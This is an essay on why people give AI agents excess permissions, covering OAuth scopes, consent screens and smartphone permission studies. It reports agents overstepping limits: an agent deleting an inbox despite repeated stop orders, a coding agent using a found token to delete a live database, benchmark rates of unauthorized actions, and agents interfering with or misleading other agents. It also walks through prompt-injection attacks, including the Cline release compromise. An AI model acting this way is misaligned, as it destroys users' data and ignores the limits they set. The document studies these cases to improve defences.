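# Why people give AI agents too many permissions, and how interfaces could help

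## What it means to give an AI agent permission

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task for a user by choosing and calling tools, which are operations such as reading an email, deleting a file or making a payment. People use agents to sort mail, book travel, write software and shop, all of which require access to the accounts, files and money involved. Users often grant more access than the task requires. The extra access may go unused for months, but it increases how much the user can lose if something goes wrong.

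*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as usually having a language model, a prompt that defines what the agent does, a memory of past conversations and user data, and a set of tools. In the paper's flight-booking example, the model works out from the request that it needs a travel reservation tool and the traveller's name and date of birth. It plans to search for flights, supply payment details and make the booking, then calls the tool with the relevant data at each step. Some agents do all of this unattended. Others take the name from memory and the dates from the request, and stop only to ask for a card number.

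The model produces only text. When that text is a request to call a tool, ordinary software around the model either runs the request or refuses it. A permission, in the strict sense, is access or authority enforced by this software or by the service the tool connects to.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems such as files, databases and search engines. The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them on its own, based on the conversation. It recommends keeping a human in the loop but does not require any particular form of user interaction. Whoever builds the agent therefore decides what, if anything, the user sees before a tool runs.

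### Access, approval and instruction

Suppose a lecturer asks an agent to arrange her trip to a conference. The job needs two days of her calendar, one email thread with the organisers and up to $600. During setup, she connects her whole calendar and her whole mailbox, letting the agent read, send and delete email, and she lets it use a saved card. She types, "Check with me before you book anything." Later the agent shows her a $340 fare and she presses a button to approve it. She would probably say that she gave the agent permission at each of these points, but she did something different each time.

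A user who connects her mailbox to an AI agent gives it access to her account. The grant lasts until she withdraws it, and it covers messages that have not arrived yet. Services commonly handle such grants through OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow one service to act on her account at another without handing over her password. The mail service will then carry out any request that falls within the grant, whatever she intended when she made it.

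The button approved a single action, booking that fare, and the software waited for her answer before doing it. In practice, little may separate approving one action from approving many. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows a prompt asking permission to run a project's tests. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop the agent from asking about similar ones, approve it and hand later decisions to an automated reviewer, or refuse. Two of the three ways to approve the command also affect whether later commands need the user's approval.

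Her typed sentence was an instruction that no software enforced. It became part of the text the model reads, so it would probably influence what the model tried to do. According to Anthropic's documentation, permission rules "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", and instructions do not change what the software allows. Lecture slides from UT Austin make a related distinction between what an agent can touch and when it must ask. A user can type a wish about either into the chat, but the software won't enforce it.

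### Too much access and too little

Let G be everything the agent's access allows it to do, and N everything the task needs it to do. Overgranting is the part of G outside N, meaning access or authority the task does not need. Undergranting is the part of N outside G, meaning access the task needs but the user has withheld. The lecturer's trip involves a large amount of overgranting.

| | The task needs | The agent has | The excess |
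|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Two days | The whole calendar | Every other day |
| Mail | One thread | The whole mailbox: read, send, delete | All other mail, and the power to write in her name or delete at will |
| Money | Up to $600 | A saved card | Everything from $600 to the card's limit |

Both errors can occur in the same grant. If the lecturer also withholds her date of birth and the airline requires it, the agent can delete ten years of mail but cannot book the flight. Wu and colleagues found both under- and over-permissioning among their participants, so the remedy cannot simply be to grant less. The size of the excess is also a poor measure of the danger. Seeing 363 extra days of a calendar is a loss of privacy, but the power to send mail may be worse, even though it is only one extra ability.

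All of this depends on what "needed" means, and there are at least three possible measures. The most obvious is the task, which makes N the least access with which the agent can do the job. An outsider can often check this measure, but it is less exact than it looks. As Wu and colleagues point out, an agent works out much of its behaviour while it runs, so nobody may know beforehand which data a request will require. For example, the organisers' thread might refer to an invoice in a different thread. Old mail might show that the lecturer hates early flights, and reading it would help the agent book a better trip, though the agent hardly needs it to book one.

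A second measure is what the user says she wants. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that blocks an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. This rule fails both a user who wants to book through a specialist travel service and one who never wants the details shared. Wu and colleagues mention travellers who would rather type in their departure city than let an agent take it from the phone's location sensor.

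The user's stated wishes may also differ from what she would accept on reflection, once she understood what the access made possible. Suppose the lecturer is booking a domestic flight and has told the agent to give the booking site whatever it requests. A badly written booking tool requests her passport number, which the task does not need. Her stated preference allows the agent to share it, but on reflection she would very likely refuse, because she was thinking of seat choices and meal options when she wrote the instruction. Her stated wishes can also be stricter than her considered ones. She might say that no software may ever use her card, then decide on reflection that a hard limit of $600 would suit her well.

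For most purposes the task is the best starting point, because the user and the designer can both inspect it, but it should not be the final test. If the lecturer understands that the agent could book faster with her card and still prefers to type in the number herself, she has granted too little for the task but has not made a mistake. What she would accept on reflection is the hardest of these measures to observe, and also the most useful to know before treating a click as her decision.

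### When an agent goes beyond the request

Overgranting means giving an agent too many permissions, which users often do without noticing. It differs from overreach, in which an agent acts beyond what the user asked for, whether or not its permissions allow the action. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) draws the distinction with the example of an engineer who has access to a company's live systems and restarts another team's service without being asked. Nothing blocked the restart, but any company would still treat it as an incident.

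The two often come together. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, ran an agent called OpenClaw on her real inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening she asked what it was doing and told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals, but it kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

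Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation so the model can keep working with it. Her instruction was lost in the process. The same setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). The lost instruction explains how the deletions started, but not why new orders to stop had no effect for three minutes.

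Whether Yue gave the agent more permission than it needed depends on how the task is defined. Her request, as worded, required only permission to read. She evidently also meant the agent to delete mail once she had agreed, so the full task arguably required permission to delete, but only with her approval. That condition existed only as a sentence in the conversation. If the software had blocked every deletion until she approved it in a prompt, her mail would have stayed where it was even if compaction had erased her instruction.

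Instructions do affect what an agent does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents two versions of harmless requests, which differed only in whether they included a passage stating what the user had consented to. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code went beyond its scope at a rate of 17.1% without the passage and never did so with it. Instructions evidently have a strong effect while they are in the model's context, but a user who relies on them is betting that they will still be there when the agent needs them.

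In a second case, from the spring of 2026, an AI agent had access that nobody meant to give it. The coding agent was doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, when it ran into mismatched credentials in a test environment. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the company's live database. According to the AI Incident Database, the token existed only to manage custom web domains. In a post for the hosting company, Railway, titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token carried access to the entire account, which was "more access than the work required", and that no one had told the agent to delete a database. The two accounts differ on who was at fault for the token's broad access. According to the incident database, Railway offered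 no narrower command-line tokens, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Given the PocketOS case, the definition of overgranting has to include in G everything the agent can actually reach, including both accounts the user connected on purpose and a password in a forgotten file.

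Overreach can also happen where the permission was necessary. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two pieces of obvious rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file that is the only copy of the company's live credentials. Of the four agents they show, three destroyed the credentials. An agent cannot tidy a folder without the power to delete in it, and to limit the permission to the two rubbish files, the user would have had to do the sorting she wanted the agent to do. Overgranting can also happen without overreach, and this probably attracts less attention. If the lecturer's agent reads the one thread, books the trip and leaves the rest of the mailbox alone, she has overgranted, but the agent has not overreached and she has no reason to reconsider the permission.

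Kanchi's experiments separate the two more cleanly than any incident can. Pairs of agents worked on shared systems, each with its own assignment and with permissions that also covered the other's work. Kanchi kept the permissions fixed and varied whether the agents competed for reward, whether the list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent, and whether the list stated what interfering would gain. In the main experiment, with three models, no agent interfered when the action was missing from the list, even though the tool for it remained available. When the agents competed and the list included interfering and stated the gain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, declined to interfere in all 100 episodes, even though they stood to gain from it. With the same permissions, agents thus overreached anywhere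 from never to always, depending on the model and on how the software presented the options.

### How often agents overstep

The broadest measurement so far is in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instructions. They wrote each one up as a contract with three parts: the instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions that would exceed the user's authorization. From these contracts they built 286 tasks in ten areas of life, including travel, finance and healthcare. They ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

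The researchers deliberately made it possible for agents to take forbidden actions in the test environment. Agents could also finish each task legitimately, and a simulated user answered their questions but volunteered nothing. Every agent therefore had more access than it needed, and the researchers measured whether it used the extra access.

Agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, but more reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Among completed runs, 19.1% contained an unauthorized action. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut (23.5%), than when exposed to malicious text (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in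 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, and the researchers want studies with real users before anyone treats it as causal.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed what she authorized in one of them. This seems to me too strong as a forecast of daily life, because the test tasks all come from cases where an agent had already gone wrong, and each one puts the agent under some pressure.

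The count may also miss some failures, because the judges looked only for the actions listed in each contract. The figure is best read as a rate for awkward situations in short tasks, where nothing outside the agent could block the action. Another benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), reported a similar rate, 19.51%, for coding agents given harmless requests, also in scenarios designed to elicit the behaviour.

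### What the excess costs

The expected loss from an agent's access is the chance that the agent performs an action wrongly times the loss if it does, added up over every action the access allows. The task requires some of these actions, and the user accepts their risk to get the job done. Excess permissions add to the expected loss without helping with the task, which is the case against overgranting. They also violate least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the access its task requires. Wu and colleagues observe that designers still often give agents unrestrained access, because an agent can use only the resources it knows about.

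Overreach can turn those extra terms into real losses. An agent with access to the lecturer's whole mailbox might decline a dinner invitation because the dinner clashes with the flight. If it had access to only the one thread, it could not have found the invitation.

Agents can also make honest mistakes. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over twenty steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all twenty steps right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The 95% is an illustration, not a measurement of current agents, but any error rate above zero adds up over a long task. Broader access doesn't make a mistake more likely at a given step, but it can make the result more serious, such as an empty mailbox instead of a wrongly copied date.

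Excess permissions probably matter most when an agent reads hostile text, because an attacker will look for ways to use them. Anthropic's *How we approach security* defines prompt injection as inserting malicious text in an attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions. Suppose someone slips such text into the organisers' thread. If the agent can read only that thread and two days of the calendar, and can spend at most $600, the attacker can at worst learn a little about the trip and misdirect the $600. If the agent has the full mailbox, the attacker can also request a password reset for one of the lecturer's other accounts, have the agent forward the reset email, and have it delete the traces.

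Something like this has already happened. Kanchi describes the case of Cline, a coding tool with millions of users, whose developers used an agent to sort incoming problem reports. Sorting was the agent's only task, but it shared broad credentials with the system that published new versions of the software. An attacker compromised the agent with hostile text, a technique called prompt injection, and the shared credentials allowed the attack to reach the product through an unauthorized release.

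Narrow access does not prevent every kind of harm. Kanchi tested two defences that blocked every attempt by one agent to act on another's work, but neither detected when agents exaggerated the urgency of their own assignments, which could still do damage. Similarly, an agent given exactly the $600 and the two days that the lecturer's task requires could still buy her a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city.

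## What phone users noticed and understood when apps asked for permission

People gave software more access than it needed long before AI agents existed. There is a long record of this on smartphones, because Android and iOS make apps request access to things like the camera, contacts and location, and researchers have studied how people respond.

A permission request can fail in three ways. The user may not notice it, may misunderstand what it covers, or may understand it but give an answer that suits the moment and not the app's later uses of the same access. A more conspicuous prompt might help with the first problem but not the third, because even a sensible answer can also apply to later uses the user would have refused.

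### Lists shown at installation

Android originally listed an app's permissions once, on the last screen before installation. The user could accept the whole list or do without the app. Google did not vet apps at the time, so users were left to read the list and protect themselves.

To find out whether people looked at permissions when installing an app, Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online and met 25 others in person. They asked the second group to install a coupon app on their own phones while thinking aloud, without telling them that the study was about security. After each participant had passed the permissions screen, the researchers asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people they could score, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew that such a list existed, and ten did not know it was there. In the online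 survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Four out of 24 (about 17%) is an imprecise estimate by itself, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 37%, but the survey reassuringly found nearly the same rate using a different method and different people.

Three of the ten participants who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. One participant had worried about apps knowing her location until so many apps asked for it that she stopped minding. This is probably habituation, in which a person responds less to something as it is repeated without consequence.

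People who did read the list often misunderstood it. The online survey asked each person three questions, drawn from a set of eleven, about what a particular permission allowed. Only eight of the 302 people who answered all three got them all right, and the average score was 21%. The marking was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. But the people interviewed in person also did poorly, correctly explaining an average of 39% of the permissions of an app they already used. When the researchers asked whether the app could send text messages without the user's knowledge, nine of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing.

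Many of the errors were overestimates of what a permission allowed. Android grouped the permissions under headings in large type, and people seem to have relied on the headings. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of people thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, almost as many as the 35% who knew it let the app place calls. One participant thought "Personal Information" included his passwords. Felt and colleagues suspect that overestimating permissions does harm, because someone who believes that every app gets dangerous powers has little reason to read the next list.

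The text-message question also showed a problem that clearer wording would not fix. To know that an app cannot send text messages, a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for sending them and notice that it is missing from the list, and Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. Even a participant with some experience writing Android apps got this wrong, because he did not know whether texting had its own permission and guessed that two others covered it.

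Some people did act on what they read. In the online survey, 57% said they had decided against an app because of its permissions, although only five of the 25 people interviewed could give details of such a decision. Two of those five understood few or none of the permissions on their own app. Only two of the 25 paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had cancelled an installation because of them. Felt and colleagues hoped such people might protect everyone else by writing critical reviews, and six participants had learned about an app's permissions from user reviews or the press.

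### Prompts at the moment of use

Felt and colleagues advised against letting users grant permissions one at a time until users understood permissions better, since more choices would complicate the screen without giving people more control. Apple and Google did so anyway, using prompts that appear while an app is in use. Apple had introduced these with iOS 6 in 2012, and Google followed with Android 6.0 in 2015. Users install an app without approving a list of permissions. When the app first tries to use the microphone, for example, the phone shows a prompt, and the user can refuse and still keep the app.

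This kind of prompt is hard to miss because it interrupts users, and it often appears while they are doing something that explains the request. If a map app asks for their location just after they tap a button to find nearby restaurants, they can probably guess why.

*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), by Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, examined how people answered these prompts in ordinary life. For six weeks, 157 people in the United States ran a research app on their own phones. The app recorded their permission decisions and, for most decisions, immediately asked for the reason. Participants denied 437 of 2,676 requests (16%), and about half the participants denied at least one.

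The most common reasons for denying a request were that the app shouldn't need the permission (41% of denials), that it would probably still work without it (40%), and that the user could always grant it later (40%). People who granted a request mostly said they wanted a feature that required it (68% of grants), and about a third said they trusted the developer. Users said they had wanted the screen to go away in only 10% of grants. Most of these people seem to have been thinking about whether the app needed the access, which is the right question if the aim is to avoid overgranting. Few people like to admit that they didn't think, though, and a reason picked from a menu may be clearer than what the person was actually thinking.

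When asked straight after granting a permission, participants said 10% of the time that they minded the app having it. At the end of the six weeks, the researchers picked permissions that participants' apps already held and asked how comfortable they would be with the app having the information concerned. In 29% of cases, the answer was "not at all comfortable". The two questions were different, though. A participant who had granted access to "storage" was now asked how she would feel about the app seeing her pictures, without being told that it already could. Bonné and colleagues suggest that people may not have realised what they were granting until they read the later question. If so, part of the 29% reflects misunderstanding rather than a change of mind.

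In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) repeated much of this work with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, each for 30 days. Participants denied 16.7% of about 36,000 requests, almost the same rate as before, and gave the same main reasons. Americans denied 12% of requests and Argentinians 25%. Across all participants, 30% of requests for the microphone were denied, compared with 12% for storage. Participants also denied 26.9% of the requests they had not expected and 12.2% of those they had. They had all answered an advertisement and let a research app monitor their phones, so the people most protective of their privacy are probably missing from the sample.

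A smaller result in the same study may better explain why people overgrant. Android 10 had just added an option to share one's location only while using the app. About 11% of participants had Android 10, and they chose this option for two thirds of the location requests they granted. They refused location requests about as often as people with older phones did (17% against 15%). Many of the people on older phones who shared their location at all hours may have done so because they had no narrower option. Participants also said they would have preferred to make 24% of all their grants temporary.

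### What people thought they had agreed to

Prompts are much harder to overlook than the old lists, but they are shorter, and people still misjudge what they cover. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, showed 359 Android and iPhone users real permission prompts and asked what an app could do once the user had agreed. Each person answered questions about four groups of related permissions, which both systems request together. 6.1% got all four right. This doesn't show progress from the 2.6% who passed the 2012 test, because the questions and respondents were different.

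The table gives some of the results for Android, where roughly 60 to 75 people answered each question.

| What the prompt asked to do | What agreeing also allowed | Share who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Access your contacts | Reading the email address of your Google account | 24% |
| Access your contacts | Saving new contacts | 33% |
| Make and manage phone calls | Reading the phone's unique ID, which can be used to track you | 24% |
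| Record audio | Recording while the app is in the background | 63% |
| Access your calendar | Adding events | 63% |

People could not have known from "make and manage phone calls" that the app would also get a number identifying the phone. Other permissions allowed less than people assumed. Over a third thought that permission to take pictures also let an app look through pictures already on the phone, which required a separate permission on both systems. Shen and colleagues found that people tended to do worse on groups that contained more permissions.

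Better design evidently helps. When iPhone users saw a location prompt that offered a choice between "always" and only while using the app, 83% understood that "always" included times when the app was in the background. In a 2013 study by other researchers, only 17% of people knew that apps in the background could have the same powers as the app on the screen. The studies are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large, and the most likely explanation is that people learned what the broader option meant by seeing the narrower one.

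Misunderstanding a permission seems to lead people to grant somewhat more access. In a second survey, Shen and colleagues presented 1,200 people with three imaginary apps and compared the decisions of people who did and didn't understand the permission. Across the three apps and two operating systems, those who understood granted less in five of six comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. On Android, 83% of the people who misunderstood the location permission granted it to an app for paying energy bills, but so did 74% of those who understood what the app would get.

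A system can also fail to tell people that an app won't prompt them. Apps built for older versions of Android received all their permissions at installation, even on newer phones. Shen and colleagues examined 4,636 phones in 2018 and found at least one such app on 62% of them. Of the Android users they surveyed, 38% thought such an app would ask again before using its access, so they would have assumed it had no access if they saw no prompt. Google has since restricted these apps.

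### Reasons written by the party that wants access

On iPhones, the app's developer writes a short reason that appears inside the system's prompt. In a 2014 online survey, Tan and colleagues found that people were significantly more likely to approve a request when it came with a reason, even if the reason gave little information. According to Cao and colleagues, Tan's team also examined about 4,000 iPhone apps and found that only 19% of requests included a reason. Apple now requires developers to provide one.

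Cao and colleagues studied permission decisions people made on their own Android phones, where apps can choose whether to explain a request. Participants denied 7.1% of the requests that followed an explanation and 15.4% of the others. The difference remains after controlling for the type of permission, the app and the user, but I doubt that explanations halve refusals, because the denial rates leave some refusals out. An Android app often explains its request in its own window, with a button such as "Not now". A user who presses it may never see the system's prompt, in which case the refusal isn't counted. The researchers identified 540 refusals of this kind, compared with 1,804 explanations that led to a recorded decision. Including them would raise the denial rate for explained requests to roughly 28%, well above the rate for unexplained ones. This estimate is crude, and some people may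 have dismissed the same window several times, but it puts the size and even the direction of the effect in doubt.

The reasons apps give are not always reliable either. Liu, Leng and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the Android apps they examined gave any reason. Shen and colleagues report that, in the same study, a significant share of the reasons mentioned only basic access when the app was requesting more. Users are badly placed to allow for this, because many mistake the developer's case for access for a statement from the phone itself. More than half (54.7%) of the iPhone users in Shen's survey did not know that developers write the reasons, and most of these believed that the system did. Some interviewees thought the reasons looked too uniform across apps to come from developers.

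Since 2021, Apple has also required apps to ask before tracking a person across other companies' apps and websites. People appear to refuse tracking far more often than they refuse access to the camera or microphone. This makes sense if people mostly grant permissions to get a feature they want, because tracking seldom gives them one. Exact refusal rates are uncertain because the figures come mostly from advertising and analytics firms, some of which count all users while others count only those who saw the prompt.

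### When one answer covers many uses

Suppose a woman lets a map app see her location because she is lost. The app then reads her location every few minutes through the night. She noticed the prompt, understood the word "location", and answered reasonably, but she may well object to what the app did next.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. In her theory, privacy depends on whether the flow of information follows the norms of the setting it came from, not just on whether the information stays secret. She describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. When a patient tells her doctor her diagnosis in confidence, the flow follows the norms of medicine. If the doctor passes it to her employer, the subject and the type of information are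 the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaks those norms.

In the map example, only the terms have changed. The phone is still sending the woman's location to the same company, but she gave it in return for directions, and at three in the morning she isn't asking for any. An ordinary permission prompt names the app and the type of information but leaves out almost all of the terms. Shen and colleagues mention a real case from 2018, when it emerged that Facebook's Android app had uploaded the call histories and text messages of users who had granted it access to them. Some users found out only when they downloaded the data Facebook held about them.

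For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged every time an app used a permission and sometimes took a screenshot as it happened. Apps used their permissions more than 100,000 times per person per day, mostly for harmless things such as checking whether the phone was online. In three quarters of all uses, the person had no sign that the app was running. Android showed an icon when an app used GPS, but apps had other ways to find the phone's location, and the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

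At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants some of their own screenshots, told them what the app had been accessing and asked whether they would have prevented it. They said they would have blocked 35% of 423 accesses. Their main objection was that the access had nothing to do with what the app was for. They would have blocked 29% of accesses by apps they could see or otherwise tell were running, and 43% of accesses by apps running out of sight.

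This 35% is about twice the share of requests that people deny in real life. Participants in the 2015 study had nothing to lose by saying no, whereas someone who denies a real request may lose a feature they want. The participants also judged many separate uses of a permission, not just the first. Both differences probably contribute to the gap, but the studies cannot show how much is due to each.

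Apps requested sensitive resources such as location and text messages about once every 20 seconds, too often to ask the user each time. Phones therefore ask once and apply the answer from then on. Wijesekera and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing a participant's answers when the same app used the same permission more than once. The first answer matched later ones only 51.3% of the time. With 35% of accesses blocked overall, two unrelated answers would agree about 55% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²), so the first answer did not help predict later ones. When the researchers treated an app in view and the same app out of sight as separate cases, agreement rose to 83.5%. One extra question, asked the first time an app used its access in the background, would have captured much of what people cared about. The researchers estimated that the average participant would have seen 34 prompts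 in the first week under this scheme, and fewer after that.

The 51.3% probably makes asking once look worse than it is. Each participant judged only 10 to 15 screenshots, so few can have involved the same app and permission, and the researchers chose the screenshots for variety. Two years later, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) described a larger field study with 131 people. The researchers built a predictor that granted or denied requests based on a person's past decisions and behaviour. It prompted the user only when the situation had changed and it could not predict her choice. According to LERSSE's *Predicting Smartphone Users’ Permission Decisions* (2017), a summary from the researchers' laboratory, the predictor matched people's decisions 96.8% of the time and made a quarter as many errors as existing phones. That implies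 that asking only at first use gave the wrong answer in about one case in eight. This is much better than a coin toss, but apps use their permissions so often that it still adds up to a great many accesses the user would have refused.

Part of the trouble may be that phones offer only two choices, allow or deny. *SmarPer* (2017), another system for learning people's preferences, also let them give an app partial information. Participants chose this option in almost a third of their decisions, and 73% found it useful.

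Users can correct a bad answer later in the phone's settings, and many people who denied a request said they were counting on that. But few people look at the settings. They accounted for only 5% of the decisions Bonné and colleagues recorded and 8% of those Cao and colleagues recorded. Of the 20 people Shen and colleagues interviewed, two checked their permissions regularly and eight said they never would. When the interviewers had them look, five quickly found something they had not expected, including one who wanted to know why WhatsApp had location access.

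### From phone apps to AI agents

A phone app has a fairly settled purpose and can request only a short, fixed list of things. Most people in these studies decided by judging whether a request fit the app's purpose. They didn't need to know the theory of contextual integrity to see that a weather app needs their location and a torch doesn't need their contacts. Wu and colleagues pointed out that an agent's needs emerge as it works. Its purpose also changes with every task. The lecturer's agent may book a flight today and draft a reference for a student tomorrow. Almost any request could be reasonable for some task, so knowing what kind of agent it is doesn't help her much. She has to know what it is doing at the moment, which is harder to see than an app's purpose.

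The mismatch between one answer and many uses is therefore likely to be worse with agents. On phones, whether the app was in view was a good predictor of whether the user would accept what it was doing. Agents are designed to do much of their work out of view, so that distinction helps little. The task may be the nearest equivalent. If the lecturer lets the agent read her mail to plan a trip, that is only weak evidence that she would let it read the same mail to write the reference. The phone results suggest that asking once per task would fit people's wishes better than asking once when they connect the account, though the phone studies didn't test this.

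The reasons an agent gives for its requests also call for more caution than those in a phone app. A phone developer writes one reason that every user sees and a journalist can check, whereas an agent can write a new one for each request and adapt it to the person reading. If hostile text has taken over the agent, the same compromised model will be explaining why it needs access. Felt and colleagues hoped expert reviewers would help protect users, but that protection is also weaker with agents, because two users of the same agent may never see the same request, while every user of a phone app saw the same list of permissions.

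The denial rates should not be applied to AI agents. They describe people deciding mostly whether an app may collect information, on phones sold between about 2010 and 2020, while an agent may also ask to spend money or delete files. The behaviour of the Android 10 users is a better guide. They granted less location access when a button let them allow only the part they wanted, without having to learn anything about how apps track location.

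## How OAuth consent screens bundle access

When someone connects an online account to an AI agent, the account provider decides how to divide access into permissions, and the agent's developer decides which permissions to request. The user can often only accept or refuse all of them together.

### From the click to the token

The lecturer's agent starts with no access to her mail. When she presses "Connect", the agent's software sends her browser to a page run by her mail service and passes the service the developer's identity and a list of requested scopes. A scope is a named bundle of access that the service has defined in advance. Gmail has one scope for reading all messages, another for sending mail, and a third for reading, writing, sending and permanently deleting all mail.

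She signs in on the mail service's own page, so the agent never receives her password. The service then shows a consent screen that names the agent and briefly describes the access it requests. If she clicks "Allow", the service sends her browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code. The software exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to every later request. For each one, the service checks only that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the operation.

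Access tokens expire quickly, and Google's normally last about an hour. Because the trip may take weeks to arrange, the software can also request a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without involving the lecturer. Google cancels a refresh token that goes unused for six months, but an agent that checks her mail every morning never reaches that limit. The grant can last for years after the conference unless she withdraws it or something else ends it, such as a password change.

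Software often uses this kind of standing access when the user is away. One example is data aggregators, companies that fetch people's bank records for other apps. Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025) reports that customers open their banking apps about twice every three days, while a JPMorgan employee complained in a memo that aggregators were collecting data several times a day, "even when the customer is not actively using the app". The customers had agreed to this access in advance. JPMorgan was seeking payment for it at the time, so it had a reason to stress the burden.

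### Where the excess comes in

Some of the excess access is built into the scopes developers can choose from. Gmail has no scope that limits the lecturer's agent to the organisers' thread, and Google Calendar has none that limits it to a range of dates. If her mailbox holds 40,000 messages and the thread has 12, a developer who requests only permission to read mail still gets access to 39,988 messages the agent doesn't need.

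Services can define narrower scopes. Google Drive, for example, has one that covers only the files a user picks for an app or that the app created. A 2023 extension to OAuth, Rich Authorization Requests, also lets an app describe the access it wants in detail, such as a payment of a stated amount to a named merchant. The grant could then include the lecturer's $600 limit, but only if the company holding her money supports the extension.

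A consent screen can turn several requests into one decision. Suppose an agent requests permission to read mail, send mail and edit the calendar, and a user objects only to sending mail. If the screen has just "Allow" and "Cancel" buttons, she has to grant all three permissions or none. The OAuth standard allows a service to grant fewer scopes than the app requested, provided that it tells the app, and Google now shows separate checkboxes for many requests. Even then, a developer can program the agent not to work until she ticks every box.

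Developers may request every permission at once because one long list takes less work than several well-timed requests, and because a feature added next month won't fail for lack of access. Sometimes they request too much by mistake. When Niantic released the game Pokémon Go in 2016, the iPhone version requested full access to players' Google accounts. Niantic said that this was an error and that it had used only basic profile information, and Google later reduced the permission. By then, millions of people had installed the game, and most of those who signed in with Google had presumably given it far more access than it needed.

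A token that remains valid after its task is finished can also be stolen. Most OAuth tokens work for whoever holds them, much like a hotel key card. In August 2025, attackers obtained tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, reports that they used the tokens for at least ten days to export data from Drift customers' accounts with Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records. The customers had knowingly connected a legitimate product, and its access was still active when the attackers obtained the tokens.

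### What people notice and remember

The best-known experiments on these screens concern signing in to websites with a Facebook or Google account, where the website usually requests profile data. In *My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!* (2013), Egelman gave people in a laboratory the option of logging in to websites through Facebook. He varied how trustworthy the websites were, how much information they requested and how the consent screen was laid out. None of these changes had an observable effect on what people did, probably because they did not read the screens. About 15% refused to log in through Facebook, citing privacy.

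In the exit survey, 88% of participants broadly understood what data the websites would collect. They had seen Facebook's consent screens many times and had learned roughly what logging in with Facebook involved. Egelman considers this a form of informed consent, but the same familiarity kept people from noticing when one website requested more data than another.

Bauer, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues reached a compatible result in an online study with 424 participants, *A Comparison of Users' Perceptions of and Willingness to Use Google, Facebook, and Google+ Single-Sign-On Functionality* (2013). Participants based their beliefs about what Google or Facebook would share largely on their preconceptions about those companies, and the text on the consent screen did little to change those beliefs.

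In 2013, people's preconceptions about what websites would request were fairly accurate because most websites requested similar permissions. Such preconceptions are probably less accurate for agents. One agent may request permission to read a calendar, and another to send mail and move files. A user who assumes that connecting either agent is like signing in to a newspaper's website will be badly wrong about what it can do.

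People also forget that they have given apps access to their data. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2022), Balash, Wu and colleagues surveyed 432 Google users. Of these, 89% recalled using their Google account to sign in to another service, and 52% recalled giving an outside app access to data in the account. Half of the participants (214) took a second survey, which used records from their Google accounts. Among them, 67% had at least one outside app with access. The gap between 52% and 67% suggests that some people had forgotten, though those who took the second survey may differ from those who did not.

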